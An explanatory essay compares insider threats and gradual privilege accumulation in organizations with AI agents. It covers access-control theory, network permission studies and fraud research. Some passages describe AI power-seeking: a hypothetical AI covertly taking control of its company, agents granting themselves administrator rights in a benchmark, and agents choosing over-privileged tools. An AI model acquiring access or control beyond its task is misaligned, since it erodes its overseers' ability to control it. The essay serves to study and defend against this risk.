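# Insider threats and the growth of bureaucratic power as analogies for AI agents

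## The question and the concepts it needs

People who work inside an organization have access that outsiders lack, such as keys, accounts, files and signing authority. Some misuse it. Others gain far more access or influence than anyone intended without breaking a rule, because each increase had a reason and someone with the authority to approve it did. Party secretaries and city officials have built careers this way. Companies now give AI systems their own accounts and tasks, which raises the question of whether these systems could gain too much access or influence in the same way.

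In an invented example of this pattern, Marta joins the accounts department of a mid-sized manufacturer as a clerk who can read supplier invoices. In her fourth month she gets the right to correct supplier records, including bank details, because typing errors keep delaying payments. In the ninth month a colleague goes on parental leave, and the finance manager lets Marta enter payments in his place. When he returns, nobody withdraws the right. In month fourteen the manager, tired of holding up payments, lets her approve those under €5,000. In month nineteen the firm installs new approval software, and the IT department makes Marta the software's administrator because she knows the process best. This lets her set the amount above which a payment needs a second signature. By the end of her second year she also compiles the monthly report that the auditors read.

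Marta can now create a supplier, enter a payment to it, approve the payment, raise the limit on what she can approve alone, and write the account of what happened. Nobody at the firm decided that one person should control every step of a payment, and Marta may never use that control to steal.

An AI agent could take Marta's place in this example. The firm gives it a login for reading invoices, and over two years the same manager and IT staff add the same rights for the same reasons, until the agent has all the access Marta had.

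### Insiders, privileges and the rules that limit them

An *insider* is a person or system that an organization has trusted with access to things it values. Marta and the agent are both insiders. Security specialists disagree about whether the word implies wrongdoing. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has one definition that covers any person with authorized access and another that covers only an entity that uses its access in ways the grantor did not approve. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use the narrower sense, in which an insider betrays trust, and extend it to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". The broad sense fits this subject better, since Marta has betrayed nobody and the question is how she became able to. *Insider risk* is the harm that could follow from trusting insiders, whether or not they intend it. The US cybersecurity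 agency CISA also includes unintended harm. Its *Defining Insider Threats* covers cases from espionage to an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

A *privilege* is a recorded right to read, change or run something in a computer system. According to NIST's entry, an authority defines these rights, and policy or rules embody them. Marta's knowledge of the process and the auditors' reliance on her report are part of her position, but they are not privileges, because a list of her rights would not include them.

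*Privilege creep* is the build-up of rights that occurs when an organization grants new ones without withdrawing old ones. According to TechTarget's definition, it happens mostly when employees change roles and keep their old rights for a transition period that never formally ends. Marta's cover for the parental leave is an example.

*Privilege escalation* means gaining a right that nobody intended to grant, either by exploiting a flaw or by combining permitted operations. In *Privilege Escalation*, the security organization MITRE describes the familiar version, in which an adversary with ordinary access uses weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities to reach something like an administrator's account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls the version without a flaw *semantic privilege escalation*. An agent makes a sequence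 of tool calls that are each authorized, but their combined effect exceeds the intended scope of the authorization. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer list and permission to send email can mail the list to a stranger.

*Least privilege*, one of two old rules for limiting access, gives each person or program only the rights its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the rule its classic wording. They defended it mainly because it limits the harm from accidents and errors and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. NIST's entry for *least privilege* extends the rule to processes that act on a user's behalf, which covers much of what AI agents do. Practice has always fallen short of the rule. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that firms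 settled for giving rights by role because no one could reissue a person's rights for every task. A clerk therefore has the same rights all day, even when the current task needs only some of them.

*Separation of duties* (SoD) divides a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. NIST's entry for the term gives the example that a person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A firm can enforce this separation in advance, by declaring two roles incompatible, or when the task is carried out. The two-person rule is an example of the second method. It lets any authorized user do the first half of an operation, but a different authorized user must do the second.

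An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and data. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) lists its parts as a large language model, tools, credentials and an objective. Chu adds that an agent keeps state from one exchange to the next, unlike a bare model that takes one input and returns one output. A two-year story like Marta's requires some continuity of this kind, either in the agent or in its accounts.

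### What sets accumulation apart

*Authorized accumulation* is growth in total access or influence through steps that were each permitted at the time. It is easy to confuse with several better-known things.

Investigators of a break-in look for the moment when the intruder lacked permission. Marta's file contains no such moment, and she hasn't abused her access either. Paying an invented supplier next Tuesday would be an abuse, with a date and a broken rule. The control she gained over the previous two years determines how much damage she could do that day. Abuse and the growth of control can each occur without the other: a clerk in her first month can leak invoices, and a clerk who controls the whole process can retire with a clean record.

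An ordinary promotion is harder to distinguish from accumulation, because it also gives someone a great deal of power with everyone's permission. But if the directors had made Marta head of payments, they would have considered all her new powers together. They would have compared her with other candidates, told the auditors, and perhaps appointed a second signatory. In accumulation, people approve each increase separately and nobody decides on the total. The distinction is blurry, since many promotions only formalize power that someone has already accumulated.

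Privilege creep is narrower than accumulation because it covers only recorded rights that exceed what the job requires. Suppose the manager had withdrawn Marta's right to enter payments when her colleague returned, then restored it a year later because her duties by then required it. Her rights would match her job and satisfy least privilege, but she would still control the process because the job itself had grown too large. Chu's semantic escalation has a related limit, since it applies only when the combined effect exceeds an intended scope. No one at the firm had ever written down what Marta's rights, taken together, should not allow.

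### The argument

The case for worrying about AI agents in this connection has four premises:

1. Steps that each have permission can add up to great access or influence.
2. Checks that judge one step at a time tend to pass such sequences.
3. AI agents are in a position to take such steps.
4. They might do so, by intention or without it.

So organizations should watch the total as well as the step.

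Computer security researchers have long observed that permitted steps can add up to more access than a user currently has. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of those who have access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. In month nineteen, Marta's list of rights shows that she can approve payments up to €5,000. But she also sets the limit, so she could raise it and then approve a payment of €500,000, and both steps would be permitted.

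Step-by-step checks can miss this because an approver who sees a request for one modest right, with a good reason attached, has grounds to agree. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing an agent's permissions one by one can find each innocuous and miss the risk in the configuration. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but have authority to approve access for others, and what it can do in practice may depend on what other agents do under its influence. Approvals do little to correct for this because, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, they rarely take account of the permissions an agent already holds or how often it has asked.

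Some checks, such as separation of duties, do cover combinations. A rule against both entering and approving payments would have stopped Marta in month fourteen. But such a rule catches only the combinations someone thought to list, and only where someone checks for them. A violation can span several systems that are each in order on their own, which is why the US government control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* has organizations consider their systems as a whole when they set policy.

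*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes AI systems deployed inside organizations as combining the broad access of insiders with the scale at which outsiders can act. Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network go further in the policy memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), saying that privileged access together with autonomy makes the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is plausible as a claim about the harm an insider could do, but it does not establish that people and AI agents get their access in the same way.

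However, an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the necessary rights when the firm assigns the task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* emphasizes. A firm might therefore find it cheaper to stop an agent from accumulating rights than to stop an employee like Marta from doing so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a roughly similar approach, in which an agent's permissions are tied to its current task and anything wider requires explicit authorization. Tying rights to tasks would have removed Marta's leftover right to enter payments, but requiring explicit authorization would have changed nothing because she had it every time.

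The premise that agents *might* accumulate power is the least certain of the four. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which they do so intentionally. A company tells an advanced system to improve AI research, and the system cuts the cost of training to a third, gains resources and a place in critical processes, and eventually uses that position to take covert control of the company. The scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence, but it does show that the early stages could look like success. Unintentional accumulation needs only a habit of taking more than the task requires, which has been measured. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. Choosing a tool once is not accumulation,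 but accumulation would begin if a firm widened an agent's standing rights to suit such choices.

*Misalignment*, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or deployers intended, would make all this more dangerous, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Marta never schemed to get her rights. Managers pressed them on her, and they could do the same with a well-behaved agent.

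### Why ordinary acts matter for AI safety

Developers try to train models not to act in ways that look like seizing power. Anthropic, for instance, lists being "broadly safe" among the aims of its constitution for the Claude models, and explains it as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. An agent that switches off a monitor or copies itself to another server plainly undermines those mechanisms. It is much less clear that an agent does so by accepting a manager's offer of the right to approve small payments.

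Tests of power-seeking face the same difficulty. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven frontier models system administration tasks in a sealed Linux environment, 2,800 in all. One task asks for a new user account that can only read the system logs. A model that also edits the configuration to give itself unrestricted administrator rights is counted as power-seeking. After correction against human judgments, the rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so the low rates are not due to the test being unable to detect power-seeking.

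These results are reassuring about agents taking access their tasks don't require. But Azarm and colleagues measure each action against the minimum its task needs, and count an escalation as safe when the task legitimately requires it. Each of the agent's acquisitions at Marta's firm could pass that test, because each came with a task that called for it. A benchmark run also lasts only ten tasks, far less than two years of work. If the danger lies in a sequence of ordinary acts, training against suspicious acts may not discourage it, unless the model would recognize where the sequence was heading.

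### How to judge an argument by analogy

There is plenty of long-standing evidence about how people accumulate access and influence, but the evidence about AI agents doing so is recent and sparse. Much of the argument therefore relies on analogies from people to AI agents. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge these analogies, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same color as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too, because the logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

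The philosopher Mary Hesse required instead that the shared features be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature one wants to infer. That is a little too strict, since mathematicians draw good analogies that involve no causation. Paul Bartha's more general test requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the inferred one. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. Which differences are critical depends on what the connection was.

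The differences between Marta and a language model mostly don't matter here, because her salary, pension and body don't explain how she came to control the payments. She gained that control because she kept rights after the reasons for them had ended, each approver saw only one request, her good work made the next grant easier, and no one was responsible for the total. An agent whose rights all lapse at the end of each task lacks the first of these features, so an analogy based on leftover rights fails for that agent, though one based on the growth of the job itself might still hold.

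Even a sound analogy may support only a weak conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that give a conclusion some degree of probability from arguments that show only that it deserves investigation. A historical case in which someone rose to power by permitted steps can show that the same possibility deserves investigation in AI agents, but it cannot be used to estimate how often agents will do this.

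## How permitted changes in access add up to control

The worry about accumulation begins with the premise that individually permitted steps can add up to great access. In the 1970s, researchers turned this premise into a mathematical question about computer systems and worked out how hard it is to answer. Later researchers measured how far someone can get through a real network using ordinary grants of access.

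### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table called the *access matrix*. Each row stands for a *subject*, which is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an *object*, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, because one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the *rights* that the row's subject has over the column's object, such as the right to read it or to own it.

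The matrix changes only through *commands*. A command has a list of operations and some conditions, each requiring a particular right to be in a particular cell. If all the conditions hold, the operations run in order. Otherwise, nothing happens. The only six operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting one, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. Commands have no loops or branches. Harrison and colleagues kept them this simple to study permissions alone, without general-purpose computing power in the commands.

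A stripped-down version of Marta's firm shows how this works. It has three subjects (the head of purchasing, the finance manager and Marta) and two other objects (the supplier register and the payment ledger). The head of purchasing owns the register, the finance manager owns the ledger, and Marta has no rights at all. The firm allows three commands:

```
ADD-CLERK(owner, person, register)
   if own is in (owner, register)
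   then enter create into (person, register)

NAME-DEPUTY(owner, person, ledger)
   if own is in (owner, ledger)
   then enter deputy into (person, ledger)

STAND-IN(person, ledger)
   if deputy is in (person, ledger)
   then enter approve into (person, ledger)
```

The head of purchasing runs ADD-CLERK so that Marta can set up new suppliers. The finance manager runs NAME-DEPUTY so that someone can cover for absences. During the manager's next holiday, Marta runs STAND-IN. The matrix now looks like this, leaving out the empty columns for the three people:

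| | Supplier register | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | own | |
| Finance manager | | own |
| Marta | create | deputy, approve |

Marta can now create a supplier and approve a payment to it. All three commands met their conditions when they ran. The head of purchasing dealt only with the register and had no reason to look at the ledger. The finance manager gave Marta only a title, but it allowed her to get the right to approve payments herself.

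The firm might want a rule that nobody who can create suppliers may approve payments. It cannot write this rule directly, because conditions in the model can require the presence of a right but not its absence. It could get the same effect by giving each employee one token, which is a kind of right, and rewriting ADD-CLERK and STAND-IN so that each requires the token and deletes it. An employee who used the token to get one right could not then get the other. But the two commands belong to different departments, which would have to agree on the change.

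### The safety problem

Before naming Marta as deputy, the finance manager could have asked whether this would ever let her approve payments. This is an instance of the *safety problem*, the problem of determining whether a given set of commands can be used, from a given starting matrix, to add a certain right to a cell that did not have it before. If so, Harrison and colleagues call the system *unsafe* for that right. They don't mean this as a criticism, since any useful system lets people gain some rights.

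Simply asking whether a right can spread often gets a trivial answer. The right to approve can spread because the finance manager owns the ledger and can always make somebody a deputy. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest making the proposed change on paper, deleting from the matrix everyone the person asking trusts not to pass the right on, and checking what the remaining subjects can do. If the manager enters "deputy" for Marta and then deletes both department heads, Marta can still run STAND-IN, so the manager learns that naming a deputy amounts to handing over approval.

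With three commands, anyone can work this out by hand. But Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every matrix and every set of commands.

The proof by Harrison and colleagues uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one of the cells, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a designated final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine. A right is only a label in a cell of the matrix, so it can stand for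 a symbol or a state as easily as for permission to read or write.

Suppose the tape begins with the symbols W, X, Y and Z, the head is over the second cell, and the machine is in state q. The matrix then has four subjects, one for each of these cells. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and the third owns the fourth, which records the order of the cells. Each subject has its cell's symbol as a right over itself. The second subject also has the right q over itself, which records the machine's state and the position of the head.

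Each possible move of the machine becomes a command. For example, the machine in state q might read X, write Y, move left and go into state p. The command for this move requires that one subject owns another and that the owned subject has the rights q and X over itself. The command then deletes q and X from the owned subject, gives it Y instead, and gives p to the owner. When the head moves right past the last cell in use, a different command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

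The matrix never contains more than one state label, so at most one command can run at any time, and the matrix simulates each of the machine's moves in order. The label for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that solved the safety problem for every system would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

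Finding a separate algorithm for each system is also impossible, because some Turing machines can imitate all the others. If a system's commands encode one of these, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix, even though the commands never change.

### What can still be decided

The theorem rules out only a method that can decide for every system whether it is safe. Someone can still prove that one particular system is safe, and there can be an algorithm for a whole class of systems. To keep readers from concluding that access control is hopeless, Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem with a result about the grammars that define programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people have proved that a grammar for the language Algol is unambiguous.

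The undecidability proof also depends on an endless supply of new subjects to serve as tape. In a system that never creates subjects or objects, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, so a computer could in principle check them all. This may still be impractical, because Harrison and colleagues proved that the question for such systems is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

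They found that the question is much easier to answer for one class, the *mono-operational* systems, in which each command performs a single operation. A command in such a system cannot both create a subject and give it rights. New subjects therefore start with no rights and are interchangeable, so a search for a leak never needs more than one of them. After that, the search only has to consider commands that enter rights, and a finite matrix can hold only a limited number of rights. If there are *g* kinds of rights, *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, the shortest sequence leading to a leak has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps, which guarantees that a search will end. Marta's firm is mono-operational, with four kinds of rights, three subjects and five objects, so its limit is 97 steps, far more than she needed.

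Few real systems belong to this class, because creating a file normally makes its creator the owner, which takes two operations. Using the token to keep Marta from getting both rights would also take her firm out of the class, since ADD-CLERK would then delete one right and enter another.

The proof for mono-operational systems contained a mistake that textbooks copied. Tripunitara and Li (2006) found it thirty years later, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The original proof assumed that commands that delete rights can never help cause a leak. But under the 1976 definition, a leak occurs whenever a right enters a cell that lacked it immediately before. Suppose a system has one subject, who already has the right, and two commands, one that deletes it and one that enters it. The right can leak only if it is first deleted and then entered again. Tripunitara and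 Li's corrected proof shows that the class is still decidable, though with a somewhat larger limit in some cases.

Harrison and colleagues had asked in 1976 whether a right can turn up anywhere new, and argued briefly that their method also covers whether it can reach one particular object. Tripunitara and Li list five ways this argument fails. For example, somebody may destroy the object and create it again, which erases the mark that the argument relies on. They then proved that the narrower questions are undecidable too, including whether a particular person can ever get a particular right over a particular object, which is what an employer would want to know. The main theorem from 1976 needed only a trivial repair, for machines that start in their final state.

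Part of the disagreement is about what should count as gaining a right. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare the outcome with the starting matrix, so regaining a right held at the start doesn't count as a leak. Harrison and colleagues counted even a right that a command adds and immediately deletes, because someone could copy a file in that moment. Harrison and colleagues' definition suits a firm that worries about secrets, while Tripunitara and Li's is better for asking how much control someone ends up with.

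### Taking and granting

Another way to get a decidable system is to fix the commands in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection operations "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways" and gave a fast method for checking one set of them. This became the *take-grant model*, which Snyder developed further in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980).

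The model replaces the matrix with a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and an arrow from one point to another shows the rights that the first has over the second. If Anna has the *take* right over something, she can take any right that it has. If she has the *grant* right over something, she can give it any right that she has. Subjects can also create new points, with whatever rights they like over them, and remove rights that they have. The graph can change only in these four ways.

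An example adapted from Snyder shows that the arrows can mislead, because a right can move against an arrow's direction when both people cooperate. Anna has the grant right over Carl, and Carl can read an archive. Anna can pass rights to Carl, but she has no right to take any from him. So she creates a folder over which she has both the take and grant rights, and gives Carl the grant right over it. Carl grants the folder his right to read the archive, and Anna takes that right from the folder, so she can now read the archive too.

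This is also why the question is easy to decide. In a graph that contains only subjects, one subject can get a right if another already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two, whichever way each arrow points. If the chain includes objects, the condition is more complicated, but a computer can still check it in *linear time*, which means that a graph twice as large takes about twice as long.

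Connectedness assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates, and people often won't. Snyder therefore gave a way to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can reach someone. In some graphs, everyone on a long chain must act, so an outcome that the rules allow may need an unlikely conspiracy. He also defined *theft* as getting a right without any original owner granting it. An owner may still take part by granting something else, perhaps after being deceived about where it will lead. The finance manager did much the same by granting a deputyship, though without being deceived.

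### How far control could spread in a real network

For a large organization, size is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Nobody can trace several million permissions by hand, even when tracing them would give a clear answer. In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon used a computer to trace permissions at one unnamed organization.

They built a graph of who can control what. Its points are machines, user accounts and security groups, which are sets of accounts that receive rights together. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. A machine has an arrow to every account that logs in on it, because someone in full control of the machine can act as its users. An account has arrows to the groups it belongs to, and accounts and groups have arrows to the machines they administer. Following the arrows from any machine shows everything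 a person who controlled it could eventually control.

The organization had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, with about 4.5 million arrows between them. Most of the arrows were group memberships. The login records covered eight and a half days in March 2007. Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to. Control could spread from 981 of them to more than 1,000 other machines each. The researchers stopped counting at 1,000 for reasons of confidentiality.

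This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, which exaggerates the danger if they don't. Dunagan and colleagues therefore repeated it under the most favorable assumption, that no login recurs and each can be misused only at the moment it happens. Control of a typical machine still spread to over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

They explained that many "locally reasonable decisions" had added up to a risk that no one would have accepted as a whole, and that large organizations had no tools for noticing this. Some of the arrows existed because administrators had moved from one set of servers to another and kept their rights over the old ones. Others were created for convenience. In one example, an administrator sets up a machine for a presentation before anyone has chosen the presenter, gives a large existing group rights over it, and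 forgets to withdraw them afterwards.

Dunagan and colleagues also wrote Heat-ray, software that looks for a small number of arrows whose removal would break the graph into separate pieces. It proposes these removals to an administrator, who accepts or rejects them, and it uses the answers to estimate which other changes would be acceptable. After one round, the number of starting machines from which control could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453. After ten rounds it was 41, a reduction of 96%. The ten rounds involved examining 9,000 proposals and accepting 1,745, which took less than three hours in total. These numbers come from recalculating the graph without the arrows in the accepted proposals, so the organization still had to make the changes.

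The best evidence that the combined effect of access grants matters more than any single grant comes from comparing Heat-ray with simpler rules. One rule ranked groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they administered, and removed administrative rights from the 167 highest-ranked groups. That was slightly more than the 160 groups Heat-ray selected, yet 503 of the 1,000 starting machines could still reach more than 1,000 others. A rule that restricted where powerful accounts could log in left 776 such machines. Both rules together left 240, compared with 41 for Heat-ray. Judging each grant by its own size was sensible, but it missed many of the grants that connected large parts of the network.

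These results show how permitted grants extend the access a person could gain, but nobody in the organization had permission to use all of that access. To follow most of these paths, a person would have to act under a colleague's login, which is an abuse even if no software is broken. Marta, by contrast, can do everything in her row of the matrix under her own name. Heat-ray therefore supports the claim that individually reasonable grants can add up to too much access, but it is weaker evidence of how much any one employee may legitimately do.

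The measurements also come from a single organization in 2007. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) reports that this kind of analysis has since become standard practice for networks that run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. Even so, Ngo cites figures published by Atkinson in 2025 showing that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed still have at least one path to the most critical accounts and resources. Configurations drift away from good practice in daily operation, so networks need repeated cleanup.

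### Three routes to excess privilege

People end up with more rights than anyone intended by exploiting a flaw, combining permitted operations, or gradually accumulating access they don't need (privilege creep). The results can look identical in a list of rights, but the remedies differ.

Exploiting a flaw makes a system do something its rules forbid. In the matrix, an action succeeds although its cell is empty, or a right appears although no command's conditions were met. The remedy is to repair the software. The safety problem does not cover such flaws, because the model assumes that commands work as written.

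A person can combine permitted operations without exploiting a software fault. When Marta ran STAND-IN, the system behaved as its designers had specified, so there was no bug to fix. To prevent the combination, the firm would have to change a command or withdraw a grant, and it has to examine sequences of operations to know which one. Combining operations can also be quick. Marta could have gone from deputy to approver within a minute.

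Privilege creep happens slowly, without any clever sequence of commands, as rights keep being added and the commands to delete them are not run. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) gives the ordinary reason, that granting a right is easier than revoking one. Access reviews are meant to catch these leftover rights.

A single incident often involves more than one of these routes. *The Data Enclave Advantage* describes a breach of Microsoft in which the intruder began with an old test account that played no part in live operations. The account had accumulated high privileges over time, and the intruder used them to gain more. Patching software would not have removed those privileges, and a rule against dangerous combinations of privileges would have helped only if someone had remembered that the account existed.

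### How much excess there is

The best recent measurement comes from cloud computing, where developers write a program's permissions next to its code, so researchers can compare the two. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examines 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. The study uses software that reads each application's code to work out which permissions it needs, then compares these with the permissions the developers granted.

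The applications needed 1,896 permissions in total and had 538,390. On average, an application needed 2.4 permissions and had 683, though a small number of very generous grants inflate the second figure. Developers can use a *wildcard*, a symbol that grants every action in a service at once, and the 184 applications that did so had almost 2,900 permissions each. The median is a better guide to the ordinary case, at 9 permissions held and 1 needed. Of all the applications, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed.

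Some of the surplus permissions mattered for control. Twelve applications had permission to interfere with the records and alarms that would reveal misuse, for instance by switching off logging, and none of them needed it. To check that the surplus permissions were unnecessary, Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran functions from several applications with only the reduced permissions. They traced just one failure to a permission that their software had wrongly removed.

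The study examined each application at a single moment, so it cannot show how much of the excess access built up over time. A wildcard grants too much from the first day, but some of the excess probably did accumulate. One application had 126 permissions for an image-analysis service that its code never called, and the researchers attributed such grants to features that developers had planned but never built, or had later removed.

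Access rights can also grow when the customer does nothing. Amazon maintains ready-made sets of permissions for its customers. In December 2021, it accidentally added the right to read stored files to a set that should have allowed access only to descriptive information about them. Customers using that set would have found no new grant in their own records.

Open-source projects may be more careless than companies, but Microsoft reports a similar pattern among its commercial customers. According to its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*, identities in those customers' clouds used only 2% of the 51,000 permissions they had in 2023. Microsoft sells products for managing such permissions, and an unused permission may still be needed in an emergency, so the unused 98% overstates the waste.

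Fewer studies follow permissions over time. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked the permissions of identities that belong to software rather than people in one large organization's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. He looked for what he calls *ratchets*, groups of permission states in which at least one change cannot be directly reversed. In his illustration, an identity can go straight from Reader, a role that can only view resources, to Owner, which has full control, but must pass through an intermediate role to return. He found ratchets repeatedly across 18 separate observation periods. Parisel thinks such patterns are rare among human users, whose group memberships organizations manage more systematically. An auditor who checks the identity in this example while it is a Reader will record a low risk, even though it has been an Owner and can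 become one again in a single step.

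## What studies of insider cases show about time and discovery

A list of permissions shows only what people could do with their access, so researchers have collected cases in which insiders caused harm to learn what some of them did and how long it took anyone to notice. Most of these cases are frauds, which tend to leave a measurable loss and records that can be studied.

### The 2012 study of fraud in finance

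The most detailed figures on timing come from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center, which worked with the US Secret Service. Its *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 frauds committed since 2005, mostly against American banks and other financial firms. Insiders committed 67, and outsiders committed the other 13, which the researchers included for an informal comparison. The study counted only insiders who had used information technology, so it excluded a teller who just took cash from a drawer. All but one of the insider cases ended in a conviction.

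On average, the insiders had worked for their organizations for more than five years before the fraud began. Almost 32 months passed before anyone detected it, and the organization took nearly five more to report it to law enforcement. Only 47 cases had the dates needed for these averages. The researchers found no common event, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy or a change of duties, that came just before the frauds.

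The study does not track how each person's access changed, so the five years should not be read as time spent gathering it. Some of these people may have had all the access they needed in their first week. In one case, though, access did grow. An accounting firm was so pleased with an accountant's work that it made her solely responsible for the accounts of two clients, one of them a staffing agency that her own supervisor owned. She added a fake employee to the agency's payroll and collected the pay for six years, taking more than $100,000. The supervisor noticed the missing money only when preparing to buy a house. The firm had authorized the accountant to work without anyone checking the accounts, but that authorization did not cover inventing an employee.

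Cummings and colleagues' first finding is that "low and slow" frauds did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The claim about detection is close to a truism, and the evidence about damage is thin. Frauds that lasted less than 32 months cost an average of $382,750, and longer ones cost $479,000, a difference of only 25%. The researchers acknowledge that they found no definitive correlation. The largest loss in the study, $28 million, would have pushed either average far higher, so neither can include it. One more big case in either group could have changed the result completely.

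The slow frauds in the study, those lasting 32 months or more, consisted of 58 separate thefts on average, excluding one extreme case with 756. Small thefts can stay below the amount that requires someone else's review. For example, a firm may require a manager to approve transactions over $10,000. Marta sets a threshold like this at her firm.

Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, and other employees' frauds lasted 18. The researchers suggest that managers had better access to information and less supervision. But among the non-managers, the frauds of the six accountants lasted 41 months on average, while those of the 14 customer service employees lasted only 10. Accountants were often the first and last people to check the books. The samples are small, but they suggest that rank matters mainly because fewer people check a manager's work. In more than one case, a manager altered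 customers' account statements and then broke the rules by insisting on delivering them by hand, supposedly as good service.

Few of these frauds required technical skill. In 52 of the 80 cases, the insider used access that the organization had granted at some point, and in five more the insider got around a process by non-technical means. Only six of the insiders held technical jobs.

Software played little part in discovery either. Among the frauds whose means of discovery was known, audits uncovered 41%, other non-technical means, such as customer complaints and suspicious colleagues, uncovered 39%, and fraud-monitoring software uncovered 6%. This information was missing for 45% of the cases, so the 6% amounts to about three frauds. Cummings and colleagues point out that software may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage, and the study would not have included those.

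The researchers also drew a diagram of how managers' frauds develop, including a loop they call the "insider trust trap". An organization comes to trust a manager after long and loyal service, so it relaxes its controls and grants the manager more privileges. With weaker controls it discovers less wrongdoing, so it trusts the manager even more. The researchers present the diagram as a set of hypotheses because they could not quantify every link. The loop would work the same way with an honest manager, so it is one of the few parts of the study that concerns the growth of a manager's control as well as theft.

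### How the other studies compare

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2004), an earlier study by the same two institutions, examined 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen were frauds, and the rest were sabotage or theft of intellectual property. The study does not report an average time to detection, but its other results resemble those of 2012. In 87% of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands, and in 78% they were authorized users with active accounts. People with no responsibility for security detected 61% of the incidents, and more than half of those people were customers.

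The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, gathered a much larger set of cases for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which produced 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Automated monitoring of transactions or data exposed only 3%.

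Both studies that measured duration found that frauds by people in senior positions lasted longer and cost more:

| Study and position | Length of fraud | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues: non-managers | 18 months (mean) | $112,188 |
| Cummings and colleagues: managers | 33 months (mean) | $200,106 |
| ACFE: employees | 8 months (median) | $50,000 |
| ACFE: managers | 14 months (median) | $125,000 |
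| ACFE: owners and executives | 23 months (median) | $475,000 |

The overall figures of 32 and 12 months are far apart, and the median for the 439 banking and finance cases in the ACFE data is only 8 months. Part of the gap arises because the 32-month figure is a mean and the 12-month figure is a median. A few very long frauds raise a mean but barely affect a median, and 5% of ACFE's cases lasted more than five years. Taking the midpoint of each time band ACFE reports gives a mean of roughly 18 months across all industries. Most of the remaining difference probably reflects which cases each study included. Nearly all the 2012 cases led to convictions, whereas organizations referred only 54% of ACFE's cases to law enforcement.

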